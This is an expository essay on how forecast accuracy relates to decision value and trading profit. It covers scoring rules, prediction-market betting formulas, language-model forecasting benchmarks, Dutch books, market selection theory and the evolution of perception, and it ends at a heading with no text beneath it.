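For a single known task, a better score guarantees a better result only if the score weights errors as the task does. A better Brier score doesn't guarantee a better result for the owner who pays 1 for a repair, because most of the score's weight is on prices she will never pay. Calibration and Blackwell's ordering don't require weights, but calibration guarantees only that users won't be misled, and Blackwell's ordering leaves most sources unranked.

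The user must also use the forecast well. Suppose an owner repairs a machine only when she thinks it more likely than not to fail, though given her costs she should repair it whenever the chance of failure exceeds 0.1. If she hears the true chance, 0.15, she skips the repair and expects to lose 1.5, whereas if she hears 0.60, she repairs the machine and loses 1. The more accurate forecast makes her worse off as long as she uses the wrong threshold. An agent with limited memory or computing power may have a similar problem, since it can't represent all the information in a good forecast.

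Finally, the forecast must not alter the outcome. Levinstein assumes that neither an agent's beliefs nor her actions affect the event, and he gives the example of a promotion, whose chance may change if the candidate bribes her boss. A forecast can also change a machine's chance of failure. If a forecast of 0.15 prompts the crew to run the machine more gently, the chance of failure may drop to 0.05. The forecast was right at first but is now too high, and the repair it justified is no longer worth the money.

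## Do more accurate forecasters make more money?

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay 1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so the price of a contract can serve as a forecast. Suppose a contract costs 0.5 and the true chance of the event is 0.6. Ana puts the chance at 0.45 and Ben puts it at 0.9. Ana is closer to the truth, but her forecast is below the price, so she bets against the event and loses 0.1 per contract on average. Ben's forecast is much too high, but it leads him to buy the contract, and he gains 0.1 on average.

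The numbers come from *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, by Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), who built Prophet Arena, a benchmark that tests language models on questions from a live prediction market. Their proof is inconsistent about whether a higher Brier score is better. It subtracts the squared errors from 1, which makes higher scores better, but the claim it is meant to prove treats them as worse. With the usual definition, where lower is better, Ana's expected score is 0.2625 and Ben's is 0.33.

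The price is itself a forecast of 0.5, with an expected score of 0.25, so it is more accurate than either Ana or Ben. This limits what the example proves, because in a yes-or-no market, anyone whose forecast is closer to the truth than the price is must be on the same side of the price as the truth, and so bets the right way. Ana is more accurate than Ben, but she loses because she is less accurate than the price.

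In *Economic Forecast Evaluation* (1991), the economists Gordon Leitch and J. Ernest Tanner asked why companies pay for professional interest rate forecasts when simple rules do about as well by the usual measures of error. They found that the size of the errors had little to do with the profits from trading on the forecasts. Profits were more closely related to how often a forecaster correctly predicted whether rates would rise or fall.

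### Profit from accuracy and profit from disagreement

Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, prove a formula that explains why both accurate and inaccurate forecasters can make money. It applies to bets whose size follows from a proper scoring rule. For the Brier score, the bettor takes the difference between her forecast and the price for each outcome and buys twice that number of contracts. If the difference is negative, she sells. Her expected profit is then:

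expected profit = score gap + divergence − trading cost

The score gap is the expected amount by which the forecast outscores the price. The divergence is the distance between the forecast and the price. For the Brier score, this is the squared difference summed over the outcomes. The trading cost is what the bettor loses because her own purchases push the price up.

For the Brier score, the formula comes from expanding a square. Let p be the forecast, q the price and o the outcome, 1 or 0. Then:

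2(p − q)(o − q) = (o − q)² − (o − p)² + (p − q)²

The left side is the profit on 2(p − q) contracts bought at price q. The first two terms on the right are the score gap, and the third is the divergence. The equation holds for each outcome separately, so it also holds for a record of past bets.

Ben's forecast is 0.4 above the price for "yes" and 0.4 below it for "no", so he buys 0.8 "yes" contracts and sells 0.8 "no" contracts. This has the same effect as buying 1.6 "yes" contracts, each with an expected gain of 0.1, for a total of 0.16. The formula gives the same total. Counting both outcomes doubles the Brier scores to 0.66 for Ben and 0.50 for the price, so his score gap is −0.16. The divergence is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, so his expected gain is −0.16 + 0.32 = 0.16.

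The table adds a third forecaster, Cleo, who says 0.65 and is more accurate than the price. It leaves out trading costs.

| Forecaster | Score gap | Divergence | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (0.45) | −0.025 | 0.005 | −0.02 |
| Cleo (0.65) | 0.015 | 0.045 | 0.06 |
| Ben (0.90) | −0.16 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

Ben earns more than Cleo only because he bets more. Both gain 0.1 per contract, but Cleo buys 0.6 contracts and Ben buys 1.6.

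The divergence is never negative, so a forecaster who scores better than the price has a positive expected profit if the trading cost is no larger than the divergence. In a market liquid enough that people can trade without moving the price much, a forecaster can always turn an accuracy edge into expected profit. But Ben's profit comes entirely from the divergence, so a profit does not prove that a forecaster has an accuracy edge.

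Other proper scoring rules have their own matching bets. For the log score, the bettor buys ln p − ln q contracts on each outcome, and the divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the score she would expect to lose by using her forecast if the price were the true probability. Gu and colleagues also prove that only the matched bet guarantees a profit to everyone who beats the price on the chosen score, apart from trivial variations such as doubling every bet or buying one extra contract on every outcome, which costs 1 and always pays 1.

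Trading costs determine whether an exaggerated forecast makes money. Some prediction markets use an automated market maker, a program that sells contracts to anyone and raises the price as people buy. If the program bases its prices on the Brier score, Ben's purchase of 1.6 contracts moves the price steadily from 0.5 to 0.9. He pays an average of 0.7 per contract, or 1.12 in total, for an expected payout of 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96. His expected loss is 0.16, equal to his score gap.

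Moving the price cost Ben 0.32, which cancels the divergence. Gu and colleagues show that the two cancel in every market of this type when a trader moves the price to her own forecast, so her expected profit equals her accuracy edge. But the largest exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, match offers from buyers with offers from sellers. A small order there may hardly move the price, so a trader in Ben's position can keep most of the 0.16.

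### How an accurate forecaster can lose

A forecaster who is more accurate than the market price on average can still lose money by betting the wrong amounts. Suppose ten contracts each cost 0.50. Nine of the events have a true chance of 0.55, and the forecaster gives each 0.48. The tenth has a true chance of 0.80, and she gives it 0.80. Her squared errors relative to the true chances total 0.044, compared with 0.1125 for the prices, so she is much more accurate overall.

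If she buys or sells one contract in each market, she expects to lose 0.05 in each of nine markets and gain 0.30 in the tenth, for a total expected loss of 0.15. With the matched bets, she sells 0.08 contracts in each of the nine markets where she nearly agrees with the price, and buys 1.2 in the tenth. Her expected profit is then 0.36 − 0.036 = 0.324. Her largest bet is in the market where she disagrees most with the price, which in this case is the one where she knows something.

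With three or more outcomes, even a single market can defeat an accurate forecaster. Gu and colleagues give this example:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Price | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| True chance | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Both the forecast and the price are far from the truth, but the forecast is slightly closer, with a total squared error of 0.918 against 0.980. Suppose the forecaster bets by Kelly's method, spending 64% of her money on outcome 1, 32% on outcome 2 and 4% on outcome 3. Per unit of wealth, she buys 0.8, 3.2 and 0.4 contracts. Her expected payout under the true probabilities is 0.08 + 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.72, so on average she loses 28% of her money.

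Gu and colleagues explain the loss by saying that Kelly's method treats the forecast as the truth. More exactly, the forecaster loses because the example measures her accuracy with the Brier score but has her bet by Kelly's method, which rewards the log score. Her log score is worse than the price's (−2.73 against −2.09) because she gives only a 4% chance to the outcome that happens 80% of the time. If she instead uses the bet matched to the Brier score, she sells 0.32 contracts on outcome 1, buys 0.44 on outcome 2 and sells 0.12 on outcome 3, for an expected profit of 0.14.

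A Kelly bettor whose forecasts have a better log score than the price also has a positive expected profit before trading costs, because her expected wealth is always at least as large as her average log growth implies. The counterexample is therefore no reason to reject Kelly betting, but it shows that a better Brier score is not enough to make Kelly betting profitable.

In another of their examples, a trader bets only on the outcome where she disagrees most with the price. Her forecast for the three outcomes is 0.61, 0.39 and 0, the prices are 0.10, 0.89 and 0.01, and the true chances are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.85. She is again more accurate than the price on squared error. Her largest disagreement is 0.51, on outcome 1, so she pays 0.10 for a contract worth 0.05. Betting against outcome 2 would be profitable, because that contract costs 0.89 and is worth 0.10, but her disagreement there is only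 0.50, so she doesn't make that bet.

These calculations all use expected profit, which ignores risk. Yang and colleagues compare two forecasters of an event that happens half the time, when contracts on either side cost 0.5. A bold forecaster always says 0 or 1 and is occasionally wrong, say 1% of the time, so her Brier score is 0.01. A cautious forecaster says 2/3 on three quarters of occasions, and the event happens on two thirds of those. She says 0 on the rest, when the event never happens. Her Brier score is much worse, 0.167, but she is perfectly calibrated.

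A client who believes the bold forecaster bets all her money each round, which nearly doubles it in expectation. But she loses everything the first time the forecaster is wrong, and her chance of lasting 100 rounds is about 37%. A client whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth prefers the cautious forecaster, because ruin is infinitely bad for her.

### Tests on language models

Yang and colleagues tested 23 language models, counting some more than once with different reasoning settings, on 1,367 events from Kalshi. In a simulation, each model bet $1 on every market, buying "yes" if its forecast was above the price and "no" otherwise. Every model lost money on average. GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, had a slightly better Brier score than the market price (0.184 against 0.187) but got back $0.943 for each dollar bet. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best return, $0.982, though it ranked tenth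 on the Brier score.

If the price itself counts as a forecaster, the rank correlation between accuracy and return across their full results is only about 0.17. Equal stakes and very noisy returns help to explain this. In the ten-market example, equal bets of one contract made the accurate forecaster lose. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.1's return runs from about $0.89 to $1.08, so its first place could easily be luck.

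Gu and colleagues ran a larger test with matched bets, using 94,453 forecasts by 18 models (again counting some variants separately) on events from Kalshi and Polymarket. They simulated the bets at historical buying and selling prices and assumed that the bets did not move those prices. The table gives the results for bets matched to the Brier score. All figures are percentages of the money spent, so the score gap and the divergence add up to the return.

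| Model | Score gap | Divergence | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0 |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8 |
| Qwen 3.5+ (B) | −58.4 | +64.0 | +5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −52.4 | +45.6 | −6.8 |

Like Ben, GPT-5.5 (B) made money even though it was less accurate than the price. Claude Fable 5 had a slightly larger score gap than Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) but a lower return, because its forecasts were closer to the prices.

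Over the whole set, however, accuracy was a good guide to profit. The five models that were more accurate than the market price each made between 25.9% and 38.9%, more than any of the other 13. Five of those 13 also made a gain, but only GPT-5.5 (B)'s was statistically distinguishable from zero. The very low correlation in Prophet Arena is therefore probably due in part to how the simulation placed its bets. We can't tell how much, because the two tests also used different models and events.

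Gu and colleagues conclude that matched betting is the only strategy that reliably turns accuracy into profit. The evidence that matched bets work well is stronger than the evidence that no other strategy does. When the five accurate models placed equal bets on every market, their returns were 20 to 30 percentage points lower than with matched bets, but subtracting these differences still leaves gains of about 2% to 9%.

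The Kelly results, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) lost all its money and GPT-5.6 Sol made about 1,250%, are harder to trust. The paper gives the Kelly stake as |p − q|/(1 − q) of the bettor's wealth, which is correct for a bet on the event. For a bet against it, the correct stake is (q − p)/q. If the price q is 0.9 and the forecast p is 0.5, a Kelly bettor should stake 44% of her wealth on "no", but the paper's formula gives a stake of four times her wealth.

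The simulation allowed borrowing when the formula gave a stake of more than 100% of the bankroll, which the correct Kelly formula never does. If Gu and colleagues used the formula as they wrote it, these oversized bets may have caused much of the instability, and the test is weak evidence about Kelly's actual method.

### Equal accuracy, unequal returns

Gu and colleagues also built artificial forecasters with the same Brier score by moving real market prices towards or away from what later happened. A "conservative" forecaster mostly stayed close to the market price, while a "dispersed" one strayed further from it. The dispersed forecaster's large disagreements with the market were less reliable than its small ones.

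When both forecasters beat the price by the same margin, the conservative one made 48.8% and the dispersed one made 44.3%. When both did worse than the price by the same margin, the conservative one lost 76.8% and the dispersed one lost 30.4%. Much of the difference comes from the amount they bet. A forecaster who stays close to the price spends little, so the same score gap leads to a larger gain or loss as a percentage of the money spent.

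Real models differ in similar ways. In an earlier set of results, seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, usually stayed close to the price. They won more than half of their bets when they disagreed with it slightly but fewer than 30% when the disagreement was near 0.5. Three others, including LLaMA 4 Maverick and DeepSeek R1, strayed further from the price, and their success rate fell more slowly as the disagreement grew.

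The first group was more accurate, averaging 0.910 against 0.862 on a version of the Brier score where higher is better, and it was also better calibrated. Yet it lost slightly more money, 8.6% against 7.2%. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty in each model's return, so it is weak evidence that more accurate forecasters lose more. The result does show that clearly more accurate forecasters don't necessarily make more money when all of them are less accurate than the market price.

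### A trial with real money

Real bets use up the offers available at a given price, unlike simulated ones. Gu and colleagues therefore gave a Gemini 3 agent $200 to trade on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026. Every two hours, the agent compared its forecasts with current prices and adjusted its positions, using bets matched to the Brier score. It made 236 trades in 129 markets and ended with $360.67, a return of 80.33% after $26.31 in fees.

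Without the three best and three worst trades, the return was 24.2%, so a few trades made a large part of the profit. The trial involved one model, one month and a very small sum. An order for a few dollars' worth of contracts is much easier to fill at the quoted price than an order for thousands of dollars' worth. Gu and colleagues say that they wanted to test whether the method could work under real trading conditions, and that the trial can't establish a reliable advantage over the market. Nicole Kagan, a co-author, works for Kalshi's research arm.

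The agent also did not need to be right about the events. It kept changing its positions as prices moved, and a trader who does this can profit by predicting the next price. Suppose a contract costs 0.50 today and will cost 0.60 tomorrow because other traders will overreact to some news. Someone who forecasts 0.60 can buy today and sell tomorrow at a profit of 0.10, even if the event's true chance is 0.40. Gu and colleagues' formula still holds for this kind of trading, but the next price replaces the truth in the score gap.

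### Being right after everyone else

Joshua Della Vedova studied accuracy and profit among people and programs trading on Polymarket. According to Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, which summarises his 2026 paper, the more accurate traders were not more profitable, because they usually traded after the price already reflected the information that made them right. MyToken's *The House Always Wins*, a news article that puts his data at 222 million trades, reports that ordinary traders picked the winning outcome more often than automated accounts but lost money because they bought later and at worse prices.

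Accuracy here seems to mean the share of bets on the winning side, which is easy to raise without knowing anything. A trader who pays 0.95 for contracts with a 0.93 chance of paying out is right 93% of the time but loses 0.02 per contract on average. Another who pays 0.40 for contracts with a 0.45 chance is right only 45% of the time but gains 0.05 per contract on average. The share of winning bets therefore doesn't show whether a trader's probability estimates were better than the market price, as the score gap does. So Della Vedova's finding, at least as these accounts describe it, does not conflict with the theorem.

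Yang and colleagues found that several leading language models were more accurate than Kalshi's prices well before an event was decided. In the last hours, prices reflected breaking news sooner than the models' forecasts did and became more accurate than the models. The same model could therefore make money by trading early and lose money by trading late.

*The Losing Winner* (Jang, Kim and Zhang, 2025) describes a language model agent that predicts the market but loses money. Gu and colleagues cite it as another case of the same paradox.

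### Where accuracy and profit agree

In one comparison of forecasts for the 2024 US elections, the more accurate forecasts were also the more profitable ones. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, compared Kalshi's prices in the month before the vote with forecasts based on polls. They scored each forecast daily and calculated how much a trader would have made or lost by betting according to a given poll-based forecast at Kalshi's prices.

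In the national presidential race, four markets without tight limits on betting, including Kalshi, had Brier scores between 0.166 and 0.185. The poll-based models did worse. Silver Bulletin scored 0.241, and FiveThirtyEight and *The Economist* both scored 0.252. Kalshi also scored better than the models in all seven battleground states. A trader who followed any of these models would have lost money in every group of presidential contests and roughly broken even in the Senate races.

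In the House of Representatives, both results went the other way. Kalshi opened contracts on 24 districts only six days before the election, and traders put less than $250,000 into them in total. FiveThirtyEight was more accurate there, scoring 0.192 to Kalshi's 0.241, and a trader who followed its forecasts would have made money, which fits the theorem. This also suggests that an accuracy edge is easiest to find in thinly traded markets, though the small sums that made these prices poor would also have limited how much anyone could earn.

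The presidential results are weaker evidence than the number of daily scores suggests. The national race had only one outcome, a Trump victory, and a constant forecast of 59% for Trump would have scored 0.168, while a constant 50% would have scored 0.25. With a single yes-or-no outcome, accuracy and profit have to agree, because anyone who gave Trump a lower chance than the market price got a worse score and lost money if they bet on the difference. The battleground states add little independent evidence, since Trump won all seven and errors in state polls tend to go in the same direction. Kalshi also supplied the trading data.

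### Guaranteed losses from inconsistent forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, treat a model's forecasts as prices and ask how much a bettor could be certain to win from the model. A Dutch book is a set of bets that wins whatever happens. Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of forecasts is open to a Dutch book exactly when it is incoherent, meaning that no single probability distribution could produce it.

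In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's return the next day would be slightly negative, 0.3833 that it would be slightly positive, and 0.8167 that it would be one or the other. The first two probabilities add up to only 0.7833. Someone could buy a third of a contract on each of the two outcomes and sell a third of a contract on the combination. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, leaving a guaranteed profit of 0.0334/3 = 0.0111 per unit staked.

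The same inconsistency also makes the model slightly less accurate. If the model raised its forecasts for the two parts by 0.0111 each and lowered its forecast for the combination by 0.0111, the three forecasts would be consistent, and their total squared error would fall by 3 × 0.0111², or about 0.0004, whichever way the stock moved. So an incoherent forecaster can improve her Brier score without learning anything about the world, though the improvement here is tiny.

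Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about 14 such events for each of 100 combinations of a stock and a date. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked against GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 against Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but models that offered smaller guaranteed profits were usually also more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. A likely reason is that more capable models are both more consistent and more accurate, since correcting an inconsistency may improve the Brier score only slightly.

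The correlation warrants some caution. Only 32 of the 105 differences in Brier score between pairs of models were statistically clear, so the accuracy ranking is uncertain. Some models may also have seen the actual stock returns in their training data, which would inflate their measured accuracy. Nobody traded at these prices, and Andrews and Sarkar use the profits to measure incoherence, not to show what a model could earn.

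Coherence protects a forecaster from guaranteed losses but does not give her an edge over anyone. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is sure every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. No one could build a Dutch book against her, but anyone who bet against her forecasts would almost certainly win.

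## Does competition favour agents with accurate beliefs?

A forecaster who loses money has less to bet with next time. If she keeps making the same mistake, her bets should affect prices less and less, until better forecasters hold most of the money. Economists call this the market selection hypothesis.

The argument that competition favours agents with accurate beliefs began as a claim about firms. In 1950 Armen Alchian argued that firms survive by making profits, whatever reasoning or luck produced them. Three years later Milton Friedman argued that firms that act as if they were maximising profits grow while others lose resources, so economists may as well assume that firms maximise profits. Neither was writing about the accuracy of beliefs. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, say that people often wrongly credit Friedman with the version about traders, which Eugene Fama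 and Paul Cootner applied to asset markets in the 1960s.

Competition can only select among the firms or traders that take part. Alchian compared it to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everyone is slow. The claim about profits also needs qualifying, because Dutta and Radner showed in 1999 that a firm maximising the expected value of its dividends will almost surely go bankrupt (reported in Blume and Easley, 2007, *Market Competition and Selection*). Such a firm pays out everything above a fixed reserve, and a long enough run of losses eventually exhausts that reserve.

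### A market that updates like a Bayesian

*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) illustrates the argument about beliefs with a simple market. Each round has two possible outcomes, say heads and tails, and traders can buy contracts on either. Each trader has a fixed belief about the chance of heads. Her utility is the logarithm of what she consumes, so she consumes the same fraction of her wealth each round and, like a Kelly bettor, divides the rest between contracts on the two outcomes in proportion to the probabilities she assigns to them.

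In this market, the price of a contract on heads is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. Suppose Dan thinks the chance of heads is 0.8, Eva thinks it is 0.5, and they start with equal wealth. The price is 0.65. If the coin lands heads, Dan's share of the wealth becomes 0.5 × 0.8/0.65 = 0.615, and the price rises to 0.685. If it then lands tails, his share falls to 0.39 and the price to 0.617.

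A statistician who used Bayes' rule would get the same numbers. If she gave equal probability at first to the hypotheses "the chance of heads is 0.8" and "the chance of heads is 0.5", she would give the first a probability of 0.615 after one head and 0.39 after a head and a tail. Her forecast for the next toss would always match the market price, so the price follows Bayes' rule even though neither Dan nor Eva learns anything.

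If one trader's belief is correct, her share of the wealth approaches 1 and the price approaches the true chance. If no trader's belief is correct, the wealth goes to the trader whose belief has the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. She is the most accurate trader by the log score, but other scores can rank the traders differently. Suppose one trader believes 0.3, another believes 0.8, and the true chance is 0.555. The second has the better expected Brier score, because she is off by 0.245 and the first is off by 0.255, but the first has the smaller divergence and ends up with all the wealth.

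Selection can also make prices less accurate. If the true chance is 0.6, the price starts at 0.55 when the two traders have equal wealth. The trader who believes 0.8 then wins, and the price ends up at 0.8, much further from the truth.

### Patience can outweigh accuracy

So far, everyone has saved at the same rate. Now let each trader have her own discount factor β, the weight she gives to consumption next round relative to consumption now. A trader with log utility saves the fraction β of her wealth, so after each toss the ratio of one trader's wealth to another's is multiplied by

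(β₁ × first trader's probability for the outcome) / (β₂ × second trader's probability for the outcome)

Prices cancel out of the ratio because both traders face the same ones. Over many rounds, the average logarithm of this multiplier approaches the difference between the two traders' survival indexes:

survival index = ln β − D(p*||p)

Here p* is the true distribution, p is the trader's belief and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. A trader whose index is lower than another trader's vanishes, meaning her consumption falls towards zero. If one trader has the highest index, prices converge to her belief.

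Suppose the true chance of heads is 0.5. One trader knows this, while another believes it is 0.57 but is more patient.

| Trader | ln β | Divergence | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes 0.50, β = 0.95 | −0.051 | 0 | −0.051 |
| Believes 0.57, β = 0.97 | −0.030 | 0.010 | −0.040 |

The patient trader wins and the price settles at 0.57. She would still have won with any belief up to about 0.60. But the process is slow. If the traders start with equal wealth, she has about a 76% chance of being ahead after 100 tosses and a 99% chance after 1,000.

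The index does not depend on log utility. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, prove that discount factors and beliefs alone determine who survives, regardless of attitudes to risk, whenever the economy's outcome is Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody could gain without someone else losing. Complete markets, in which people can bet on every possible event, guarantee such an outcome. The proof requires total resources to stay within fixed bounds, and in an economy that grows fast enough, attitudes to risk matter again.

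When two equally patient traders have equally accurate beliefs, their disagreement affects the price permanently. If the true chance is 0.5 and one trader believes it is 0.3 while the other believes it is 0.7, neither has an advantage. The logarithm of their wealth ratio follows a random walk, so each trader repeatedly comes close to owning everything, and the price keeps swinging between 0.3 and 0.7.

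### Caution, saving and missing markets

In 1992, Blume and Easley had reached a conclusion less favourable to accurate traders. As Sandroni (2000) explains in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, everyone in the 1992 model follows the same savings rule. A trader who maximises the expected logarithm of her next-round wealth ends up with everything, but if nobody does this, the winner need not be the most accurate trader. When Sandroni lets traders choose how much to save and gives them equal discount factors, the accurate traders win.

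An example shows why saving matters. A coin has a 0.8 chance of heads, and bets are at even odds. Two traders are equally cautious, with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2 (log utility corresponds to 1, and higher numbers mean more caution). Fay knows the true chance, and Gil thinks it is 0.94. Under the formulas for optimal choice in Blume and Easley's 2008 chapter, Fay bets 67% of her savings on heads and the rest on tails, while Gil bets 80% and 20%. Gil's split makes savings grow fastest, because his overconfidence happens to cancel his caution. If both save at the same rate, his wealth outgrows hers.

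If Fay and Gil choose their own savings rates with a discount factor of 0.96, Fay saves 93% of her wealth each round and Gil saves 84%. Gil spends more today because he expects to be rich. Fay's bets grow more slowly than Gil's, but her extra saving more than makes up for this. The logarithm of her wealth grows by 0.076 a round, compared with 0.020 for his.

This remedy works only if traders can bet against people who are wrong. Blume and Easley construct an economy with a single asset that returns 2 for every 1 invested. One trader knows this, and another wrongly expects 3. Both have a risk aversion of 0.5, a level at which people save more when they expect a higher return, so the optimist saves more every round. Since both earn the same true return, the accurate trader's share of their combined wealth falls from a half in the first round to under 2% ten rounds later. She could take the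 optimist's money if they could trade a contract that paid only when the asset returned 2, but without one she can't profit from knowing the true return.

### Traders who learn

Real traders revise their beliefs, and a trader whose beliefs converge on the truth can still lose everything. In *Learning in Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) prove that a trader survives if and only if her total regret never exceeds a competitor's by more than some constant. Her regret is how much lower the logarithm of her wealth is than it would have been under the best fixed way of dividing her wealth between contracts, chosen in hindsight.

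Computer scientists usually consider a learning method successful if its average regret per round shrinks to zero, but this is not enough in a market. Suppose a trader's total regret exceeds her rival's by half the natural logarithm of the number of rounds. After a million rounds, the gap is 6.9, or about 0.000007 per round, but her wealth relative to her rival's has fallen by a factor of about 1,000 (e^6.9) and continues to fall.

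A Bayesian with a finite list of possible chances that includes the true one has expected regret that stays below a constant, so she drives out any learner whose regret keeps growing. Among Bayesians who must estimate numbers instead of choosing from a finite list, those with more numbers to estimate lose. For example, if coin tosses are independent, a trader who assumes so will drive out one who also allows each toss to depend on the last. Both learn the right chance, but the second also has to learn from the tosses that the last one makes no difference.

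The Bayesian with the short list can fall behind the other learner if her list omits the true chance, even by a little. Suppose the true chance is 0.5 and the closest entry on her list is 0.501. Leaving constants aside, this error lowers her log wealth by about 2 over a million rounds. The other learner loses 6.9, so the Bayesian is still richer. Over ten million rounds, she loses about 20 and the other learner only about 8. Easley and colleagues show that small random errors in how a Bayesian weighs new evidence against old also ruin her in the long run, because her beliefs never settle. The kind of learner that competition favours therefore depends on whether anyone in the market started with the right hypothesis and on how long the market has been running.

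### Accurate prices without accurate survivors

When the true chance of heads is 0.6, the trader who believes it is 0.3 loses to the one who believes it is 0.8. She loses because she bets too much, even though she bets in the right direction as the price of heads approaches 0.8, when contracts on tails cost 0.2 and are worth 0.4. She stakes 62.5% of her wealth, the fraction Kelly's formula gives for her belief, and the logarithm of her wealth falls by an average of 0.087 a round. If she staked a tenth of that amount, it would rise by an average of 0.05 a round and she would recover.

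Kets, Pennock and colleagues simulated this market with different bet sizes in *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds*. When the two traders made full Kelly bets, only the one who believed 0.8 survived, and the price went to 0.8. When they staked 1% of the Kelly amount, both survived and the average price was close to 0.6. The trader with the lower belief has profitable bets when the price is above the truth, and the other trader has them when it is below, so wealth moves back and forth between them and the price stays near the truth. Kets and colleagues conjecture, but did not prove, that the average price matches the truth exactly as bets become very small.

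A trader who makes fractional Kelly bets acts as if she believed a mixture of her own forecast and the market price. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* uses a related idea, in which some people let the market consensus influence their beliefs, but not in a fully rational way. Traders with opposite biases can then both survive and their errors can cancel, which is impossible if only the most accurate trader survives.

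De Long and colleagues also argued in 1991 that traders with inaccurate beliefs can survive as a group through luck. In their account, almost all of these traders eventually fail, but a lucky few grow rich fast enough to increase the group's share of the wealth. Blume and Easley reply that this can't happen with a finite number of traders, because if each trader's share goes to zero, so does the total. De Long and colleagues let the number of traders go to infinity before considering the long run.

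Massari (2019), in *Market selection in large economies*, studies an infinite population of agents. His main example uses an urn that starts with one white and one red ball. Each round, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The share of red balls eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

Skilled traders can see into the urn, so they know the exact chance of red before each draw. Unskilled traders never look, and each holds a fixed belief about that chance. Together their beliefs cover every number between 0 and 1. Suppose the share of red settles at 0.73. One of these unskilled traders believed 0.73 from the start, without good reason, when the true chance was 0.5. Massari calls this trader lucky, because her belief was almost sure to be wrong but happened to fit the draws.

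If everyone's risk aversion is below 1, the skilled traders' share of wealth shrinks towards zero and wealth concentrates around the lucky unskilled trader. Unskilled traders think that prices are wrong, so they expect high returns on their bets and save more. Most of them lose, but those with beliefs near 0.73 get the returns they expected, and their wealth grows faster than the skilled traders'. With risk aversion of 0.5, the ratio of the skilled group's consumption to the unskilled group's falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of draws, or by a factor of about 1,000 over a million draws. With log utility (risk aversion of 1) both groups survive, and with risk aversion above 1 the skilled traders end up with all the wealth.

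Prices still become accurate. Once the urn holds a million balls, adding one more hardly changes the mixture, so the chance of red on the next draw is almost exactly what the lucky trader has always believed.

Massari shows that the result also holds only if the long-run share of red is random. With a coin whose bias never changes, the skilled traders survive. In a large but finite market, they keep a small share of the wealth. The example is therefore a weak objection to the claim that markets reward accuracy in practice, but it shows that accurate prices do not prove that the people who set them knew anything.

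### Natural selection and perception

In a complete market, an error about any event loses money, because somebody can bet against it. Natural selection works on the number of offspring, which many errors about the world don't affect. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Chetan Prakash, Donald Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) argues that evolution therefore tends to eliminate creatures that see the world as it is.

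The model compares two strategies for choosing between territories. A creature can't observe a territory's state directly, but gets one of a limited number of perceptions. A creature using the "Truth" strategy applies Bayes' rule to find the most probable state behind each perception, then picks the territory whose most probable state is better for it. A creature using the "Fitness-only" strategy picks the territory whose perception has the higher expected fitness, without estimating the state.

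Suppose a green patch has a 60% chance of holding ordinary food, worth 5, and a 40% chance of holding nothing. A brown patch has a 60% chance of holding poor food, worth 4, and a 40% chance of holding excellent food, worth 9. The Truth strategy compares the most probable state of each patch, worth 5 and 4, and picks green, which is worth 3 on average. The Fitness-only strategy picks brown, which is worth 6 on average.

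The theorem ranges over all possible ways of assigning fitness to states and all possible prior probabilities. If there are n possible perceptions, the probability that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth is at least (n − 3)/(n − 1). This lower bound is only a third for four perceptions, but 98% for 101.

The result depends largely on two assumptions. The first is that the Truth strategy keeps only the most probable state and discards the rest of its evidence. A creature that kept all the probabilities and weighed each state by its fitness would also choose the brown patch, so the Truth strategy does worse in the example because it discards information, not because it is accurate. The second is that the theorem covers every possible assignment of fitness to states, including ones in which neighbouring amounts of food have very different fitness values. Real environments are probably more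 orderly, in which case a perception that tracks the amount of food will often track fitness too.

Marlene Berke and colleagues raise another objection in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (2022). The earlier models gave a creature one fixed goal, but people use the same perceptions for many goals. Someone looking at a stick may want to know how well it would burn or how well it would serve as a weapon, and it looks the same either way. In the paper's evolutionary simulations, the difference between perceptions tuned to usefulness and accurate perceptions disappeared as the number of independent goals grew.

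For example, too little salt and too much are both deadly, so a creature that only has to accept or reject food could perceive both as "bad". If it can also add salt or wash it off, it needs to know whether the food has too little or too much. Berke and colleagues' argument applies only when perception stays the same as goals change, since a creature with a separate sense for each goal could do without accurate perception. Theorems about agents with many goals provide a similar argument without simulating evolution.

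### Competition among rules inside one program

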